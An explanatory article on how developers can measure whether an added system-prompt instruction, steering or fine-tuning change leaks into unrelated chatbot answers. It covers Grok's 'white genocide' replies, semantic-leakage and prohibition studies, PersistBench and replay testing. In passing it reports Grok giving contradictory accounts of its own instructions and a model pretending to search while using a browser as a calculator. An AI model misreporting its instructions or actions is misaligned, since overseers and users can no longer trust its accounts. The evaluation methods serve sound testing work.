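# Measuring how far an added instruction spreads into unrelated AI conversations

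## What off-topic leakage is and why it is measured

Off-topic leakage occurs when a developer's change to an AI system makes a subject come up in answers to unrelated questions. The change can be a one-sentence instruction, an adjustment to the model's internal workings while it runs, or further training. Developers can estimate the leakage before release by asking the model the same questions with and without the change and counting how often the subject comes up in each case.

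The best-known case involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. A baseball podcast asked for the statistics of the Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson. The reply, reprinted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), gave a figure for the season and then several sentences on farm murders and the song "Kill the Boer". Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, reproduce the reply to a user who asked how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered that it had done so twice since 2020, then added a paragraph on South Africa with no transition. A request to explain a post by Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite ended the same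 way. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a dog-show photo with the question "is this true?" and got a reply that opened with white genocide. Golbeck told Newsday (2025) that the replies kept making nearly identical points, which is odd because a chatbot's output normally varies.

xAI explained itself nearly two days after the change. Its statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's reply bot, and that this "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees from altering them without review, and to keep a monitoring team on duty around the clock. It has largely kept the promise to publish. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator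 System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found xAI regularly releasing the full text that November. There was at least one hole, though. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that a line xAI blamed for a later incident, in which Grok produced antisemitic remarks, was missing from the published history.

xAI's statement left out the wording of the modification, the name of whoever made it and any account of how it got past review. Nor did the company say what happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out. Grok also posted comments questioning the Holocaust death toll, and when The Decoder (2025) reported on them xAI had not clarified whether the same modification was responsible.

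Grok's own explanations are weak evidence for any of this because they contradict each other. On Wednesday it told CNBC that it seemed to have been instructed to raise the subject, according to the CNBC story carried by NBC DFW, *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025). By Thursday morning it said it had no such programming. It told Fortune that xAI had instructed it to accept the narrative as real, and it told Mediaite that a fine-tuning update had given the topic too much weight (*Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’*, 2025). The Wednesday answer cited X posts and press reports about the malfunction, so Grok was at least partly summarising coverage of itself. A model can sometimes copy out its instructions accurately, since they are part of its input, but it can also produce a plausible fake, and nobody outside xAI can check which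 happened here. For the same reason, Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned readers not to trust the prompt text that Grok had given one researcher.

The missing wording matters because it determines whether the baseball reply was leakage. One version of the instruction that Grok produced called for the claim to appear even in answers to unrelated queries. If that text was genuine, Grok was following its instruction. If the real instruction concerned only answers about South Africa, the baseball reply was leakage. Some evidence suggests this second case is possible. Foulds, Feldman and Pan report in *Grok’s ‘white genocide’ responses show how generative AI can be weaponized* that independent researchers got similar replies by placing a short text before the user's question. The sample they quote contains instructions to treat the claims as true and cite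 the chant, but nothing about unrelated questions. However, they give no counts, and a re-creation can't establish what xAI's prompt contained.

### How a change reaches every conversation

Developers of chatbots built on language models usually write a system prompt, a standing text that the software places before the user's message in every conversation. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked system prompts, describes this text as setting the assistant's identity, its tools, the format of its answers and when it refuses. Microsoft's prompt for its 2023 chatbot Sydney, for instance, included instructions to keep answers short and politely refuse to tell jokes that could hurt a group of people. System prompts also grow over time. Platformer mentions a 17,000-word prompt for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, in which one reader found many "hotfixes", snippets that looked like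 patches for problems discovered after release.

A directive is one such instruction, which the developer wants to apply to a stated subject or situation. Suppose a company runs a general assistant for households, and its developers add this line to the system prompt: "When users ask about home heating, mention that a government grant can help pay for a heat pump." Someone then asks the assistant for a lentil soup recipe. The model generates its answer from the system prompt and the question together. No separate software removes the heat pump line when the question is about soup, so only the model's handling of the words "when users ask about home heating" keeps the grant out of the recipe, and that handling can fail.

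Steering changes a model's internal activations instead of its prompt. Activations are long lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next as the model generates each word. The developer adds to or alters some of these numbers to strengthen a chosen concept or behaviour. Anthropic did this in 2024 to make Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration version of its chatbot. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll.

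Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers train it further, often on a fairly small set of example answers, which adjusts the numbers it uses in every later conversation. If the model learns the new pattern too broadly, the pattern appears where nobody wanted it. For example, training gave OpenAI's models a habit of mentioning goblins.

People who saw only Grok's answers had trouble telling these routes apart. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that the cause was probably the system prompt, partly because a subtler change to the model's weights would have affected only relevant questions. His claim about weights seems too strong, given Golden Gate Claude and the goblins. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the prompt, but did not rule out fine-tuning or a Golden Gate-style intervention. xAI later confirmed that it was the prompt. The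 route matters less for measurement, because the basic comparison, with and without the change, is the same for all of them.

### Leakage as a difference

An answer that brings up heat pumps in an off-topic conversation doesn't prove that the directive put them there. An off-topic conversation is one in which the developer wants the change to have no effect, and models sometimes bring up heat pumps in those anyway. So the quantity of interest is a difference between two rates, both taken on the same off-topic conversations:

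leakage = mention rate with the change − mention rate without it

The mention rate is the share of answers that mention the subject at least once. The second term is the baseline, which is the mention rate for the same model in the same conversations without the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the household assistant answers the same 1,000 off-topic questions with and without the directive, and that heat pumps or the grant come up in 31 answers with it and 4 without it. The leakage is 3.1% minus 0.4%, or 2.7 percentage points.

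The intended effect is calculated with the same subtraction, but on conversations about the instruction's subject. If the share of answers about home heating that mention the grant rises from 12% to 95%, the instruction is working as intended, and none of that rise counts as leakage. An effect can stay on its subject and still be objectionable. In February 2025 a change to Grok's system prompt briefly kept it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. As described, that change altered answers on the subject it was about, so a leakage test would have found no problem. Whether anyone should have written such an instruction is a separate question.

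Leakage also differs from a general loss of quality. Pushing hard on a model's activations can make it ramble, whatever the concept. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, a 2025 study of steering across several kinds of behaviour, steered answers averaged 44.0 for topical relevance, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting baselines. Coherence fell to 49.3, from about 88. These large losses don't measure leakage, because an answer about soup scores badly on relevance whether it wanders into heat pumps or into nothing in particular. Telling the two apart requires counting mentions of the instruction's subject.

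The mention rate is also a fairly blunt instrument, because a subject can get into an answer without anyone naming it. Leakage takes four forms, and in the household assistant they might look like this:

- Open mention: the soup recipe ends with a note that grants are available for heat pumps.
- Association: a bedtime story about a fox acquires a draughty den, a cold snap and a kindly engineer, though the words "heat pump" never appear.
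- A shift of tone or stance: asked for a neutral summary of a debate about gas pipelines, the assistant is noticeably harder on gas than it was before the directive.
- A change in how well unrelated tasks are done: the assistant fixes fewer bugs in a user's spreadsheet formulas.

Open mention, as in Grok's replies, is the easiest kind of leakage to count and the easiest for users to spot. Detecting association or stance requires comparing many answers, because a single fox story could have appeared without the added instruction.

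Worse spreadsheet work doesn't fit the definition well, because it contains nothing about heating. It still belongs in the same test, since it comes from the same change and appears in the same conversations. An instruction about answer length in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a real example. This kind of decline is hard to distinguish from the general loss of quality that any extra text or strong push might cause. One remedy is to compare it with the effect of a placebo instruction, a line of similar length and form about an unrelated, harmless topic. If spreadsheet work suffers just as much under a placebo about library opening hours, the heat pump content is not the cause.

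### Why count at all

People could spot Grok's problem from screenshots, without statistics, because the subject came up so often and was so far from topics like baseball. A leak of 2.7 percentage points would be harder to notice. A user would see it about once in 37 conversations, as a slightly odd closing sentence, and would probably ignore it. On a service that handles a million off-topic conversations a day, it would still add about 27,000 mentions. Platformer expected later interventions like Grok's to become subtler and more relevant to the conversation, which would make them harder to catch by eye.

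Reading a system prompt is a poor substitute for counting off-topic replies. Outsiders mostly can't read the prompts. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no transparency on the system prompts of frontier systems from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, but left out the descriptions of some tools. Developers can read their own prompts, but they can't tell from the wording how far the effects will reach. Riedl told 404 Media that models can respond unpredictably to such instructions, particularly when they conflict with others from the platform or the user. He said that if a prompt change was behind Grok's replies, xAI had released it without enough testing.

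The effect such a test would look for has no settled name. Studies use the terms semantic leakage, cross-domain leakage, spillover, off-target effects and specificity, which overlap but differ slightly in meaning, so a literature search has to include all of them. Semantic leakage usually refers to associations carried over from words in the prompt. Spillover is a shift in a behaviour that the change was not aimed at, regardless of topic. Specificity is the opposite property, the degree to which a change leaves everything else alone.

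The methods are also scattered across several lines of research. Agenda-setting research studies how the amount of news coverage a subject gets affects how important the public thinks it is. It provides ways to measure salience, meaning how much attention a body of text gives a subject. Steering studies check whether changing one behaviour in a model also changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), for example, tracks 67 behaviours while steering one at a time, and uses several sets of prompts because a side effect shows only where the behaviour has an opportunity to appear. Studies of prompt sensitivity show that small, meaningless changes of wording can alter a model's answers, so comparing an added instruction only with no added text is not enough.

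For the invented heat-pump directive, the whole measurement runs in this order:

1. List what the directive might bring into other answers: the grant itself, but also boilers, energy bills, cold weather and a friendlier view of electric heating.
2. Choose the off-topic conversations, along with some heating questions to confirm that the directive works at all.
3. Set up the versions to compare: the assistant with the directive, without it, and with a placebo instruction in its place.
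4. Fix the scoring rules, including what counts as a mention and whether people or a judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers) will apply them.
5. Work out how many answers it takes to detect the smallest leak that would matter.
6. Generate the answers, score them and subtract the baseline.
7. Decide whether to release the directive, reword it or drop it, and keep counting after release.

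## Listing what an instruction might bring into other answers

Testers need to list the leaks they expect before they compare any answers, starting with the instruction's own wording. In a comparison of a thousand answers written with the instruction and a thousand written without it, some words will be more common in the first set by chance alone. A tester who decides which words count as leakage after seeing the results can therefore nearly always find one.

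The subjects an instruction names are easy to list. For the invented household assistant, they are heat pumps and grants. It is harder to foresee that an instruction can also bring in things that tend to appear near its subject in ordinary writing, its own emotional tone, or what it told the model to leave out. Researchers have measured each of these effects, mostly with short artificial prompts and often on small or old models.

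### Associated words

*Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) coined the term "semantic leakage" for answers that are closer in meaning to an irrelevant part of the prompt than they should be. The title comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which continued "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". When the prompt said that a man likes koalas, GPT-4o gave his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves. The literal meaning of a figure of speech can also leak into an answer. After a sentence about a woman who got cold feet before a speech, GPT-4 wrote that she stayed home the next day with a hurt ankle.

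The researchers wrote 109 test prompts by hand, on colours, animals, food, songs, occupations and similar subjects. Each contains a concept with no logical bearing on the answer, and each has a control prompt that leaves the concept out. For the concept "koalas", the control prompt is "His favorite food is" and the test prompt is "He likes koalas. His favorite food is". The model completes both. An embedding method, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings, then measures how similar each completion is to the word "koalas". Every pair gets a score:

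- 1 if the test completion is closer to the concept than the control completion
- 0 if the control completion is closer
- 0.5 if they are equally close

The Leak-Rate is the average of these scores, as a percentage. If the concept has no influence, the two completions are equally likely to be closer to "koalas", so the expected Leak-Rate is 50%, and a rate reliably above that counts as leakage.

Gonen and colleagues tested 13 models, three from OpenAI and ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They sampled up to ten completions per prompt at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are). Every model came out well above 50%, whichever embedding method they used:

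| Embedding method | Lowest Leak-Rate | GPT-4o | Highest Leak-Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 66.8 (Llama 2 7B) | 76.9 | 78.1 (Llama 3 8B Instruct) |
| SentenceBERT | 61.2 (GPT-4) | 70.4 | 71.7 (Llama 2 7B Chat) |
| OpenAI embeddings | 72.8 (Llama 2 7B) | 85.0 | 85.5 (GPT-3.5) |

GPT-4's Leak-Rate is 61.2, 70.8 or 84.4 depending on which embeddings are used for the comparison, so a Leak-Rate means little unless the method is reported with it. Two people who did not know the purpose of the study also judged which completion was closer to the concept, and they could answer "neither". Their judgments gave Llama 3 70B Instruct a Leak-Rate of 66.7, compared with 71.2 to 77.3 from the embeddings. They agreed with each other fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.68) but only moderately with BERTScore (0.39). The automatic scores seem good enough for an average over many prompts, but rather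 poor for deciding whether a particular answer leaked.

In all five Llama pairs, the version with extra training to chat or follow instructions leaked more than the plain version. For Llama 3 8B, the BERTScore figure rose from 69.6 to 78.1. The difference was statistically significant in every pair except Llama 2 13B. This is a problem for developers because assistants are built on instruction-tuned models. Gonen and colleagues suspect that such training rewards specific, less generic answers, and that a nearby concept is an easy source of specifics, but they did not test this.

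Most of the 109 prompts only require the model to finish a sentence. The researchers also tried requests closer to what people type into an assistant. GPT-4o set a story about a child named Coral in a seaside town, with crabs and dolphins. When asked for a recipe, it suggested blueberry pancakes for a blue pan and chicken alfredo for a white one. Leak-Rates were 61 to 79% for the stories and 58 to 74% for the recipes.

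### What a Leak-Rate of 75% means

The Leak-Rate is a win rate, so a model with no leakage still scores 50%. A Leak-Rate of 75% therefore does not mean that 75% of answers leak.

Suppose that 50 answers in a set of 100 really do contain something from the concept, and that these always beat their controls. The other 50 are unaffected and split evenly, which adds 25 wins by luck. The total is 75. More generally, if a share q of the answers leak, then

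Leak-Rate = q + (1 − q)/2, so q = 2 × Leak-Rate − 1

On that reading a Leak-Rate of 75% corresponds to half the answers, 85% to 70% of them, and 61% to only 22%.

Even this is too definite, because the score records only which completion is closer, not by how much. The concept might instead shift every answer slightly. If similarity scores vary from answer to answer along a bell curve, shifting them all by a little under one standard deviation also produces a Leak-Rate of 75%. Every answer would then have changed, though a reader might not notice the change in any of them.

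Gonen and colleagues also chose concepts with strong associations so that leaks would show, rather than sampling prompts from real conversations. A published Leak-Rate therefore can't predict how often the household assistant will mention heat pumps in soup recipes. Estimating that requires measuring the mention rate with and without the directive. The study is more useful as a guide to what kinds of words belong on the list.

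### Later replications

The 13 models and their figures are now out of date. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) ran the same 109 prompts on four small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The Leak-Rates were again high, from 69 to 83% by BERTScore and from 74 to 81% by SentenceBERT. The smallest model had the lowest BERTScore rate, but the 3-billion-parameter model had a higher one than the 7-billion-parameter model.

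Part of that 3-billion score came from plain repetition. When told that a cake had tangerine orange icing, the model made the candles tangerine orange too. Smilga also noticed that the metric wrongly counted a leak when one model followed a sentence about a house painted green with "green house", which is a normal way to refer back to the house. A list of expected leaks has the same problem, so each entry needs a note on its legitimate uses.

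Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, addressed the more basic objection that the model may just be inferring plausible traits of one person. Someone who likes yellow might enjoy driving a school bus. They attached the concept to a different person, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models stayed above 50%, and four leaked more than when the concept and the question concerned the same person.

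A second experiment by Chen and colleagues gives percentages of answers, which are easier to interpret. They asked models to guess the gender of someone who had only walked past a cosmetics store or come across some other stereotypically female thing. The share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. For male and female stereotypes combined, being near the thing had 73% of the effect of engaging with it.

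This is discouraging for directives, because a system prompt accompanies every question without being about it. So do the stored facts about a user that some assistants carry from one conversation to the next. The heat-pump line has nothing to do with soup or the person cooking it, but it may still affect an answer about soup. However, Chen and colleagues deliberately kept their test prompts to a sentence or two, because a long text contains many concepts with conflicting effects. In a system prompt of several thousand words, one line about heat pumps might have much less influence.

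Eight of the nine models were small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The ninth was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. The best evidence for flagship models from 2026 comes from a study of prohibitions, discussed below.

### Tone

The mood of an added sentence can carry over into an answer even when none of its words do. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, call this expression leakage. They wrote 60 sentence openings, such as "Her passion is", and made three versions of each by putting a positive, neutral or negative sentence in front, for a total of 180 test prompts. One negative version reads "I lost my keys on the way here. Her passion is". A sentiment classifier trained on tweets then rated the first sentence of each answer. An answer counted as a leak if it had more of the added sentence's sentiment than the answer to the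 opening alone.

The 12 models were small Llama and Qwen versions, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their leak rates ran from 65 to 77% on the handwritten prompts, and from 61 to 82% on a second set of 600 prompts that software had assembled from web text. The researchers treat 50% as the no-leak value here too, so these figures need the same caution as a Leak-Rate. Negative sentences leaked more than positive ones. Among the instruction-tuned Llama models, leakage on the handwritten prompts fell as model size increased, from 73% at 1 billion parameters to 65% at 8 billion.

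Some of these leaks look like competent storytelling. In a story by a small Llama model, a painting revealed ancient civilizations and mystical creatures. When the prompt began with a woman getting an angry phone call, the painting instead revealed a dark secret about her husband's past. It is hard to call the phone call irrelevant to that story. Köprü and colleagues also left the neutral sentences out of the main score, although these would have made a natural placebo. If any extra sentence makes the answers more eventful, some of the measured shift is not due to mood.

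They also tried telling the instruction-tuned models to ignore irrelevant information. Their results don't support their introduction's description of prompting as a remedy. For the largest Llama model, the leak rate fell from 65% to 60% on the handwritten prompts and rose from 66% to 70% on the others. A developer shouldn't rely on such a line to keep an instruction from affecting unrelated answers.

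This study did not test directives, so applying its findings to them involves some guesswork. Still, a directive written as an urgent sales pitch could plausibly make unrelated answers pushier, and adding tone to the list takes little effort.

### Things the directive forbids

About 31% of the prompts analysed in *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts in software code, contain at least one instruction about what not to do. A famous example is OpenAI's instruction telling a model never to talk about goblins. The problem is that a developer who forbids a word usually has to write it into the prompt. Psychologists have long known of a similar problem in people, who find it harder to keep a white bear out of their minds when told not to think of one.

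Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for the same rebound in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to models with 20 billion parameters. They built 5,000 prompts from templates. A typical prompt asks for text about farm animals, forbids mentioning sheep, and then continues with up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of distracting text. The researchers measured how probable the forbidden word was as the next word, rather than having the models write answers.

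Distracting text on a related subject, such as cows and pigs, produced the strongest rebound overall. Grammatical filler with little content produced less, and repetition of the surrounding text produced the least. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, with almost no rebound. If the pattern holds for longer prompts, a prohibition is riskiest when the lines after it discuss related subjects, and developers tend to organise system prompts this way.

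The word "rebound" is stronger than these numbers justify. Mann and colleagues measured it relative to the same kind of prompt with the longest distracting text, not relative to a prompt without the prohibition. A word that appeared recently is usually more probable than one that appeared a thousand tokens back, whether or not "do not mention" came before it, so the main figures can't separate the effect of the prohibition from the effect of recency.

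Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, made the more useful comparison, with and without the prohibition, on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 2,500 prompts call for one-word answers, such as the capital of France, and the prohibition names the expected word. What mattered most was P₀, the word's probability before anyone forbade it. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. Rana's fitted curve is

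P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

which rises from about 5% at P₀ = 0 to about 45% at P₀ = 1.

Off-topic conversations belong at the low end, since a soup recipe is unlikely to mention heat pumps. Most prohibitions worked there. But in 62 of the 1,004 prompts with P₀ below 0.2, the model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word, and in those cases the prohibition had raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. Rana acknowledges that part of that rise comes from selecting only the failures. These cases are still the ones to worry about, because they suggest that banning a word can make it appear where it had little reason to. Rana suggests naming a category rather than the word, or saying what to do instead, but hasn't tested either. Anthropic staff also advise against lists of prohibitions.

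In longer answers, prohibitions are much better at keeping out the forbidden word. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, asked Llama 3.1 8B for descriptions, of an arctic landscape for example, with and without an instruction not to mention a white bear. Across 17 concepts, the model named the concept in 10.0% of answers when the prompt left it out, 12.3% when the prompt forbade something unrelated, and none when the prompt forbade the concept. The true rate under that prohibition may be slightly above zero, because the researchers excluded answers that broke it from their analyses of suppression. The answers that obeyed were still slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to a prompt that never raised it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

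They also examined activations, in Llama and in two other models with 7 billion parameters. A simple classifier could recover a forbidden concept more easily than one the prompt never mentioned, but less easily than one the prompt asked for. In a true white-bear effect, the forbidden concept would be the easiest to recover. In Llama, attention to the concept's words was slightly lower overall under a prohibition than under a request, although it was higher in a few of the model's attention heads, the parts that pull in information from earlier words.

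Models told to avoid a word may still use related forms of it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play Taboo in Italian, a game where a player must describe a word without using five forbidden ones. The small Gemma 3 4B followed the rule on 91% of the cards. GPT-OSS-20B followed it on 97% with reasoning and 72% without. With reasoning, its only violations were words related to the forbidden ones, as "subsidised" is to "subsidy".

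Text in a model's context can leave detectable traces in answers that never mention it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) found this in seven larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The forbidden word never appeared in the models' stories, but its theme often did. Told not to mention or hint at "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Stronger wording mostly pushed the stories away from the theme. Told to avoid every association with "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds down a highway. Short jokes showed no effect, partly because Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words.

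So for models of early 2026, the fear that banning a word will make the model use it seems exaggerated, at least in stories. A ban can still pull the model towards the forbidden subject or push it away, and searching for the word alone would miss both effects.

### The list for the heat-pump directive

This list of ten entries would be enough for a first test of the instruction "When users ask about home heating, mention that a government grant can help pay for a heat pump." The instruction and the leaks in the last column are invented.

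| Look for | Why | Possible leak |
|---|---|---|
| Heat pump, air-source, ground-source | Named | A soup recipe ends by recommending one |
| Grant, subsidy, rebate, funding | Named, with near-synonyms | Advice on learning the guitar mentions funding for lessons |
| Government, scheme, eligibility | Named, with associates | A packing list includes checking official schemes |
| Heating, boiler, radiator, thermostat | The directive's condition names heating | A detective story turns on a broken boiler |
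| Insulation, draughts, double glazing | Associates | Tips for a quiet bedroom turn into tips for a warm one |
| Energy bills, running costs | Associates | A cake recipe comments on the cost of running the oven |
| Cold, winter, warmth | Weak associates | A poem about friendship is set in the snow |
| "Pump" in other senses | Literal meanings can leak | A children's story features a bicycle pump |
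| Tone: unrequested money-saving tips, a salesman's voice | The directive is a nudge to spend and claim | A film recommendation comes with a tip about discounts |
| Stance: warmer towards electric heating, harder on gas | The directive implies approval | A comparison of gas and electric hobs leans towards electric |

Some entries are much stronger evidence of a leak than others. Even one mention of a heat pump in a soup recipe is suspicious, while a single snowy poem is no evidence at all. The table leaves out "heat" on its own because the word appears in nearly every recipe. Innocent uses should be noted beside the entries from the start. For example, "winter" in an answer is not a leak if the user asked for a winter soup.

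Before anyone has seen an answer, a few colleagues can extend the list by writing down whatever the instruction brings to mind. The list shouldn't grow much beyond this, because each extra entry adds another chance of a false alarm. The answers will still contain things nobody listed. The tester can note these and look for them in a fresh set of conversations, but shouldn't count them as findings in the set that suggested them.

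If the developers later add "Do not recommend gas boilers," the list should include gas boilers, their other names and word forms, and related terms such as gas hobs and pipelines. Both increases and decreases in how often these terms appear need to be counted. If the assistant used to mention gas hobs in 6% of cooking answers and now does so in 2%, the leakage is minus 4 percentage points, and the instruction has still changed answers it was not meant to affect.

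## Choosing the unrelated conversations to test

The tester uses the list of expected leaks to decide what to look for in the answers, but the result also depends on which questions they ask. An assistant that mentions heat pumps in one in a thousand soup recipes might mention them in one in ten answers about damp walls, so the same instruction can look harmless or alarming depending on the test set.

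### Where the subject ends

The invented directive applies "when users ask about home heating", and many questions are borderline. A heat-pump grant could help a user who asks how to cut the household's energy bills, but a heat pump won't help someone who asks how to pay this month's bill. A tenant's request for help writing to a landlord about a cold radiator is certainly about heating, but tenants usually can't replace the heating system.

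*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable rule for such near misses. The benchmark tests whether chatbots bring stored facts about a user into conversations where the facts don't belong. An answer may use a stored fact if the user asked for it, if the answer would be wrong without it, or if it makes the answer materially more useful. A connection in meaning is not enough. *Memadapter* (2026), a later paper on a related problem, reprints a version of the rule that requires the fact to help with "the stated query". That phrase matters here because almost any homeowner could use a grant, but mentioning one doesn't help answer a question about soup.

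People who apply such a rule still disagree. Pulipaka and colleagues had several people rate 50 answers for leakage on a five-point scale. Agreement between pairs of raters averaged 0.59, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The person responsible for the heat-pump directive should decide whether disputed questions count as related to it, since that depends on where the company would welcome a mention. However, that person has an incentive to count too many as related, because each leak reclassified as a "welcome mention" lowers the measured leakage rate. It is safer if two colleagues first label the questions separately, refer only their disagreements to that person, and get the rulings before anyone has seen an answer. Some questions will fall into an optional group, where a mention is fine but unnecessary, and testers can report these separately and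 leave them out of the leakage rate.

### Near, middle and far

The remaining off-topic questions need sorting by their distance from the subject. With invented examples, the whole test set might look like this:

| Group | Example | What a grant mention counts as |
|---|---|---|
| On topic | "My boiler is 20 years old. What should I replace it with?" | Intended effect |
| Optional | "How can I cut my energy bills?" | Neither |
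| Near | "Help me write to my landlord about a cold radiator." | Leakage |
| Middle | "How do I stop a kitchen tap dripping?" | Leakage |
| Far | "Can you give me a recipe for lentil soup?" | Leakage |

Leakage will probably be highest in the near group, because those conversations are the easiest to mistake for ones the directive covers. A single average would hide that, and it would also hide where a rewording helped. A clearer condition might stop leakage into the landlord letters but not into the soup conversations. The far group still needs testing because directives can leak there too, as Grok's replies about baseball showed.

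A question can be far from the directive in subject but close to it in wording. In one PersistBench case, a user with a fear of deep water asks for documentaries about deep-sea exploration, and models warn about the phobia. In another, a friend has told the user "I just need some space to figure things out". The stored facts include an ex-partner who used those exact words, and models treat the friendship like the breakup. The middle and far groups should therefore include some questions that share a word with the directive, such as how to pump up a bicycle tyre or which Hugh Grant film to watch.

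A few of the test conversations should also ask for fiction. When asked to invent a punk musician for a comic, models gave the character the user's own corporate career and typewriter collection. A similar test for the household assistant would be a request for a detective story with a boiler in it, because the story involves heating but the user hasn't asked for advice about it.

### Real, written and searched cases

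Real conversations are the best basis for estimating how often users will encounter a leak. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI takes a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has an unreleased model write the next answer. The team used this method to forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools. They did not test for topic leakage, but OpenAI describes the method as suitable for any property of a model in deployment. A developer testing the heat-pump directive would replay each conversation twice, once with the directive in the system prompt and once without it.

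Over three model releases, the replay's predicted rates correlated with the actual rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and were generally within a factor of two to five of them. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. For that model, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue worked about as well overall, but the replay had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

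Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product. These differences should affect a test of a directive less, because both versions of the assistant run in the same replay and some of the error should cancel. However, the old conversations contain only answers written without the directive. If one heat-pump mention makes another more likely later in the same conversation, replaying a single answer will miss that effect. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, though they describe those experiments as preliminary.

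Developers without traffic of their own can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, donated by people who got free access to ChatGPT in return. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations for each of three models. The resulting predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. They were right about which of two models would misbehave more in about 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. That seems good enough for a first look at an added instruction, though a household assistant's users may ask rather different things from the people in WildChat.

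Random sampling is an inefficient way to find near misses. If 5% of off-topic conversations are near misses, a random sample of 1,000 of them contains about 50, and perhaps none with a landlord. Testers can fill such gaps with little effort by writing cases themselves, which also lets them vary one detail at a time, as Gonen and colleagues did with their koala prompts. But written cases include only what the writer thought of, and someone who has spent a week on a heat-pump directive is more likely to think of boilers than of Hugh Grant. The writer also decides how many of each kind to include, so the overall failure rate on a written set doesn't indicate the rate among users.

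Searching for bad cases is the quickest way to find out what can go wrong. The tester starts with an ordinary question, varies it, and keeps the versions that make the directive leak into the model's replies. The tester can then study these failures and rerun the questions after rewording the directive. The collection is an even worse guide than a written set to how often leaks happen, because the search discards the questions that the model handled well. PersistBench is the most complete example of this method.

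### How PersistBench found its cases

PersistBench puts facts about the user, such as that they are vegetarian, in the system prompt, where some chatbots also store such facts. Unlike a directive, a stored fact contains no instruction.

Pulipaka and colleagues gave each fact and each question one of nine domain labels, including health, work, money and law, romantic relationships, and education. Leakage occurs when a fact from one domain affects an answer in another domain where it isn't relevant. In one example, the user asks where a compassionate safety net ends and a culture of dependency begins. According to the stored facts, the user's brother Kevin quit an office job to become a musician and keeps borrowing rent money. Models mentioned Kevin in their answers, although the question was about political philosophy.

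The researchers built such cases in six steps:

1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four to six facts and a question. Its instructions were to tempt a model into mixing domains without referring to the facts in the question.
2. Three models answered, and a judge model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored the leakage from 1 (none, or only useful facts) to 5 (severe).
3. A tree search selected promising cases, and Gemini wrote variations of them.
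4. Three other models answered the best cases, and the researchers kept the ones that still caused leaks.
5. Kimi K2 Thinking added irrelevant facts to make the user profiles more realistic. The final profiles in the benchmark have between 4 and 16 facts, with an average of 10.
6. One of six people read each case and threw it out if the wording seemed unnatural or the case missed the point.

The search in step 3 treats every case as a branch that can sprout variations. To decide which branch to follow, it uses a standard formula:

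priority = average leakage score + √2 × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the search has visited this branch, and N is the number of visits to the branch it grew from. The first term favours cases that have already caused leaks. The second is larger for cases the search has rarely tried, which stops it from repeatedly producing variations of its first success.

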